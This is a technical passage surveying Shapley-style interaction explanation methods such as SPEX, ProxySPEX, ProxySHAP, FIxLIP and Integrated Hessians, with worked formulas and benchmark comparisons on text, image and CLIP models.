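SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, assumes that most of a value function's Fourier coefficients are close to zero. The coefficient of a group T is

F(T) = (1/2^d) × Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × v(S), over all masks S.

This is half the difference between the average output on masks that keep an even number of T's members and the average on masks that keep an odd number. In "not bad", the even masks for the pair average 0.3 and the odd ones −0.5, so the pair's coefficient is 0.4. The coefficients for "not", "bad" and the empty group are −0.3, 0 and −0.1. Together they determine v, and they convert into Möbius coefficients:

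a(T) = (−2)^|T| × Σ F(S), over all groups S that contain T.

For the pair this gives 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, as before. Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and the other indices then follow from the Möbius coefficients.

Kang and colleagues had earlier searched directly for large Möbius coefficients, but their algorithm failed in practice because of noise. A Möbius coefficient for five features adds or subtracts 32 outputs at full weight, so the errors in those outputs accumulate. A Fourier coefficient averages over all masks, which keeps small output errors small.

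However, a function can be sparse in its Möbius coefficients without being sparse in its Fourier coefficients. An AND of 20 features has a single nonzero Möbius coefficient but about a million nonzero Fourier coefficients, each about one millionth in size. SPEX would treat all these Fourier coefficients as zero. Its predictions on random masks would hardly change, because those masks almost never keep all 20 features, but it would miss an effect that determines the output on the intact input. An image classifier that needs most of an object to be visible could behave similarly.

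### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX arranges its masks so that the coefficients fall into 256 bins, and the outputs give the sum of the coefficients in each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then has to find which group that coefficient belongs to.

To do this, SPEX runs the masks again with a chosen set of features flipped, removing those that were kept and restoring those that were removed. The flip reverses the sign of F(T) if T contains an odd number of the flipped features. Suppose we number 196 patches in binary and, for each of the eight digits, flip all the patches with a 1 in that digit. If T is a single patch, the sign reverses only for the digits where its number has a 1, so the eight flips identify the patch. SPEX takes its flips from an error-correcting code, which extends this method to groups of up to five features.

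The method repeats the procedure with three different assignments of coefficients to bins. Once it identifies a coefficient in one assignment, it can subtract that coefficient from the bins in the other two, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin. In total, this takes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(d) model evaluations, or 38,000 for 1,000 features and 29,000 for 196 patches.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, with inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences. On long inputs, it reproduced the models' outputs up to about 20% better than single-feature scores did. In HotpotQA, one of the question-answering datasets, people had marked the sentences needed for each answer. For one input of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between the three marked sentences.

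They also explained why GPT-4o mini failed a modified trolley problem where the trolley is heading away from the five people. There is no reason to pull the lever in this version, but the model chose the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative four-way interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle, which is plausible because those words are typical of that puzzle.

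Their image example is a photograph of a dog with a basketball, which a vision-language model described correctly. As one would expect, patches of the dog had positive joint effects with patches of the ball, while different parts of the dog had negative joint effects with each other, as substitutes would. But one picture is little evidence that image models in general have sparse Fourier coefficients.

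### Boosted trees instead of a code

Evaluating a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of evaluations about tenfold by assuming that large effects are also hierarchical. For example, if a group of three features has a large Fourier coefficient, some of the pairs inside it usually do too.

To check this, they took 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task and listed the largest coefficients for each input. For each group of features on the list, they calculated what share of the groups formed by dropping one feature were also on the list. The average share was consistently above 80%. However, the coefficients came from SPEX fits, so the check doesn't cover effects that SPEX missed.

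ProxySPEX fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs on random masks. Gradient boosting builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their predictions. ProxySPEX then extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to preserve the fit in the sentiment and captioning tasks. An optional last step adjusts these coefficients by regression on the sampled outputs.

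The captioning task used CLIP, with 60 to 85 image patches and words as features. In total computation time, ProxySPEX was about five times as fast as SPEX on this task and about three times as fast on film reviews with a smaller model.

Boosted trees suit hierarchical effects because the training algorithm chooses each split for its immediate reduction in error. In the exclusive-or function, splitting on either feature leaves an average output of 1/2 on both sides. Neither split reduces the error, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing either one first, although a second split on the other feature would then capture the whole interaction. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse when large effects are sparse but not hierarchical.

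### Reading scores off a leaf

ProxySHAP, the method that Thies and colleagues introduced in 2026, also fits boosted trees but skips the Fourier step. It has two stages, with an optional third:

1. Run the model on sampled masks and fit the trees to the outputs.
2. Compute the trees' exact interaction scores from their leaves.
3. Estimate the interaction scores of the trees' errors and add them.

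By default, the method draws every mask size equally often. Nearly empty and nearly complete masks therefore appear far more often than they would if all masks were equally likely.

As described above for exact tree methods, each leaf requires some features to be present and others to be absent. Take a leaf that predicts 0.6 when features 1 and 2 are present and feature 3 is absent. Its contribution to the multilinear extension is

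0.6 × x₁x₂(1 − x₃) = 0.6x₁x₂ − 0.6x₁x₂x₃.

The pair {1, 2} therefore has a Möbius coefficient of 0.6 and the triple has −0.6. At k = 2, Shapley-Taylor divides the triple's −0.6 equally among the three pairs. Faith-Shap gives each pair half of it, −0.3, and each single feature −1/6 of it, +0.1:

| Group | Möbius coefficient | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2} or {3} | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
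| {1, 2} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| {1, 3} or {2, 3} | 0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| {1, 2, 3} | −0.6 | no score | no score |

Both sets of scores add up to 0, as they should, because neither the empty mask nor the full mask reaches the leaf. Summing the scores from every leaf of every tree gives the exact scores for the whole surrogate.

A leaf that requires m features to be absent has 2^m Möbius coefficients, so expanding the product becomes slow when m is large. Thies and colleagues avoid this expansion with formulas that need only four counts: how many features the leaf requires to be present, how many it requires to be absent, how many are in the scored group, and how many of those in the group must be absent. For a Shapley-Taylor score of size k, the formula is a single closed expression. In their timing tests, the direct calculation was usually between twice and more than 10,000 times as fast as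 going through Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow as 4^D for trees of depth D.

Tree depth is also an assumption about the model. By default, ProxySHAP uses 100 trees of depth 6, so the surrogate has no joint effects among more than six features. It can approximate an effect among 20 patches only by combining effects among six or fewer.

### Correcting the trees

Because the scores are linear in the model's output, the network's score for any group is the trees' exact score plus the residual's score. The residual is the network's output minus the trees' output on each mask. ProxySHAP can estimate its score with the sampling formula from *SHAP-IQ*. The corrected scores would be exact if the sample included every mask.

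The correction works best when the trees fit well, because its variance depends on the square of the residual. If the residual never exceeds a tenth of the largest output, the variance bound for sampled masks requires only a hundredth as many evaluations. For pairs among 196 patches, this reduces the number of evaluations from 418,000 to about 4,200.

That calculation assumes the correction uses fresh masks, but ProxySHAP reuses the masks it trained the trees on. Trees usually fit their training data better than new data, so the residuals on those masks tend to understate the trees' errors on other masks. Thies and colleagues still found that splitting the sample into separate training and correction sets gave worse scores, presumably because each step then had less data.

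They recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of sampled masks is much larger than d^(k−1). In their tests on tabular data, it improved pair scores on datasets with up to 90 features if the sample was large enough. For triples, it made the scores worse on datasets with more than 30 features, even with large samples. But without the correction, more samples can't remove the error that comes from the trees' limited form.

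### What the 54 datasets test

To measure errors, Thies and colleagues needed exact scores, which they obtained in different ways depending on the input size:

| Explained model | Datasets | Features | Source of exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 14–25 | Every mask |
| Film-review classifier | 1 | 14 | Every mask |
| TabPFN, a neural network for tables | 22 | 12–25 | Every mask |
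| Boosted trees for tables | 24 | 30–1,776 | Leaf formulas |
| Graph networks for molecules | 2 | 25 and 35 | Exact method for graphs |

ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by a factor of ten or more. KernelSHAP-IQ, the regression method described earlier, was sometimes better for pairs on datasets with roughly 30 features and large samples. A simpler surrogate with one coefficient for each feature and each pair also had lower error than the trees in some cases, but fitting it becomes too slow when there are many features.

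The method also ran on three datasets with more than 1,000 features, where 2,000 trees of depth 3 worked better than the default. This shows that the computation scales, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy on large neural networks. In every dataset with more than 35 features, the model being explained was an ensemble of boosted trees, which should be easy to imitate with other boosted trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this possible advantage and point to their results on neural networks and on synthetic games with 70 and 90 features. For image classifiers, they compare the method with exact scores only up to 25 regions.

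The main comparison also measures errors in the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices. The leaf formulas cover Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, but a surrogate that is accurate for one index may be inaccurate for another. At k = 2, a user who wants Shapley-Taylor scores can at least compute the single-feature scores directly from the network and use the trees only for the pair scores.

### Patches and captions in CLIP

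The most extensive use of surrogate methods on images is in models that match pictures with text. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called FIxLIP. Its value function is the similarity that CLIP or a related model assigns to a partly masked picture and a partly masked caption. The surrogate is a sum of scores for single features and pairs of features, fitted to these similarities by least squares.

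They considered Faith-Shap but chose weighted Banzhaf interactions, which fit v over masks that keep each feature independently with probability p. At p = 1/2, this is Faith-Banzhaf. A larger p puts more weight on masks that leave most of the picture and caption intact, which are closer to the inputs the model saw in training. With 196 patches, p = 0.9 would keep about 176 on average. Faith-Shap has no such setting, but weighted Banzhaf interactions give up efficiency, so the fitted scores need not add up to the change in similarity.

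Independence also makes the masks much faster to evaluate. CLIP turns the picture and the caption into separate lists of numbers and compares them only at the end. A user can therefore process 1,000 masked pictures and 1,000 masked captions, then compare every picture with every caption to get a million outputs from only 2,000 network runs. These outputs contain less information than a million independent masks would give, because each masked picture and caption appears in 1,000 of them. Baniecki and colleagues measured a speedup of about 20 times for the model runs and five times for the whole procedure.

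They say it is unknown whether Shapley weights can be split between pictures and captions in this way. Faith-Shap's own weights can't be, in general. If a mask's weight is a factor for its picture part times a factor for its caption part, and depends only on the total number of features kept, then each additional feature must multiply the weight by the same amount. Faith-Shap's weights don't follow this pattern, because they fall towards the middle sizes and then rise again.

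The number of features depends on the version of CLIP. The coarser version divides a picture into a 7 by 7 grid, so 49 patches and a caption of 10 to 30 tokens (words or word pieces) make roughly 60 to 80 features. The finer version uses a 14 by 14 grid, so a picture with a 30-token caption has 226 features and 25,425 pairs, which Baniecki and colleagues considered too many to fit. They first scored the features individually, kept the 72 with the largest scores, and then scored only the 2,556 pairs among those. For a 30-token caption, their rule keeps 10 tokens and 62 patches, so the other 134 patches get no pair scores. As with selecting influential words beforehand, this can discard patches that matter only in combination.

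One test of FIxLIP used pictures assembled from four photographs, such as a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, with a text naming one to four of the objects. The score was the share of patch-word interaction strength that had the expected sign, positive between a word and its own object and negative between a word and the other objects. When the text named all four objects, Shapley values for single features scored 0.37 on the coarser version of CLIP. FIxLIP scored 0.85 with Banzhaf weights (p = 0.7) and 0.86 with Shapley weights. This is strong evidence for scoring pairs in such pictures, but not for preferring Banzhaf weights, whose advantages here are speed and control over the masks.

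Thies and colleagues repeated part of this work on 200 captioned photographs from the MS COCO collection. They used p = 1/2, about 60 to 72 features, and between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls. For a given computing time, trees without the correction gave better explanations than FIxLIP's original regression or ProxySPEX. An obvious reason in the smallest runs is that 72 features have 2,629 coefficients, counting the constant, and ordinary regression can't determine that many from 1,000 outputs. The correction took about ten times as long and did not help.

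### Judging a surrogate without exact scores

Without exact scores for 72 features, "better" in these comparisons needs another meaning. One common measure is R² on masks that the surrogate has not seen:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of v from its mean).

A perfect surrogate gets an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the mean output gets 0. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 random test masks per input. For CLIP, Thies and colleagues divide by the sum of the squared outputs instead of the sum of their squared deviations from the mean, which can give a poor fit a high score. If outputs average 20 with a standard deviation of 2, always predicting 20 scores 0.99 on their version. The two versions are therefore not comparable unless the outputs average zero.

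The choice of test masks matters as much as the formula. If each of 196 patches is visible with probability 1/2, a sample of 10,000 masks will almost certainly contain none with fewer than 60 or more than 136 visible patches. A high R² on these masks doesn't show how well the surrogate predicts the network's output on a nearly complete picture.

A surrogate can fit well across all masks and still give wrong pair scores. In the eleven-worker game with an average loss of 0.1 per pair, the payoff of a lone worker was enough to reverse the sign of the Shapley-Taylor pair scores. A surrogate that gets only this payoff wrong, predicting 1 instead of 0, has an R² of 0.993 when all masks count equally. Its Faith-Shap scores are nearly right, but all its Shapley-Taylor scores are wrong.

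Errors in individual pairs can also be too small to notice in the overall fit. If a model's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 across random masks, leaving out the Fourier coefficient of a pair with a Banzhaf interaction score of 0.1 lowers R² by only 0.016. A surrogate with an R² of 0.9 could therefore be missing six such pairs.

Insertion and deletion curves test whether an explanation can identify the features that matter most. For each number of features, the user finds the masks with the highest and lowest outputs according to the explanation, then runs the real model on both and plots the results. The larger the area between the two curves, the better the explanation separates helpful features from harmful ones. With single-feature scores, finding these masks only requires sorting the scores. With pair scores, sorting isn't enough, because the best set of five features may not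 contain the best set of four. Checking every set takes too long, so Baniecki and colleagues search greedily, adding one feature at a time.

This test is closer than R² to how people use explanations, but it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores, so doubling every score selects the same masks and produces the same curves. It also checks only the masks that the search selects, so it misses any error in a pair's score that doesn't affect the selection.

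*Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) applied FIxLIP to a version of CLIP for medical images. That model's software splits "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Much as pixels can be merged into regions, the paper used a grammar parser to join such pieces into phrases and treated each phrase as one feature. This reduced longer captions from more than 70 features to fewer than 15.

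With 50,000 masks per explanation, grouping tokens into phrases did better on short captions, both on adjusted R², which penalizes a surrogate for having many coefficients, and on the insertion and deletion curves. On captions of more than 30 words, grouping did much better on adjusted R², but ungrouped tokens did slightly better on the curves. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the ungrouped scores track the model's scattered attention to background words, but if the model responds to those words, a faithful explanation should include them. The R² comparison also favours grouping for a reason unrelated to medicine, because removing whole phrases creates a different game with fewer joint effects to fit. Phrases are easier for a doctor to read, which is a good reason to use them, but neither test shows that the model treats each phrase as a unit.

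### Second derivatives instead of masks

Integrated Hessians, the method behind the "this movie was not bad" comparison by Janizek and colleagues, avoids masks altogether. It applies Integrated Gradients twice, first to the model's output and then to each feature's score, which divides those scores into single and pair effects. If the blank starting input is all zeros, the score of features i and j is

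2xᵢxⱼ × ∫∫ αβ × fᵢⱼ(αβx) dα dβ, with α and β from 0 to 1,

where f is the model and fᵢⱼ is its second derivative with respect to the two features. The factor of 2 counts both orders of the pair. All the scores together add up to the change in output between the blank input and the real one.

For f = x₁x₂x₃, the continuous version of the three-way AND, each pair scores 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and each single feature scores 1/9. Applying the Shapley value twice gives these scores, which differ from both the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores.

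Integrated Hessians also responds to behaviour that masking can't detect. The models x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ have the same outputs when each feature is either 0 or 1, so every index based on masks gives them the same scores. Integrated Hessians gives the pair 1/2 in the first model and 4/9 in the second, because the models differ at inputs such as (1/2, 1/2). For a picture with a black starting point, these intermediate inputs are darker copies of the whole image, so the scores describe how the network responds as the picture brightens rather than how it responds when parts are missing.

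An advantage of this method is speed, because standard software can compute the second derivatives of one pixel with all the others in about the time of a few ordinary gradient calculations. A user can therefore score one pixel against the other 50,175 without sampling any masks. There are still as many pixel pairs as for any other index. A ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so networks built from ReLUs also need a smooth replacement for those units, and the scores then describe the altered network.

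Baniecki and colleagues compared FIxLIP with XCLIP, a method for CLIP that builds on Integrated Hessians and scores only pairs of one patch and one token. XCLIP did best on the assembled pictures when the text named all four objects, at 0.92, but poorly on the insertion and deletion curves. They attribute the poor result to XCLIP not scoring single features, or pairs within the picture or within the caption. On the finer version of CLIP, XCLIP's published code ran out of memory for captions longer than 24 tokens.
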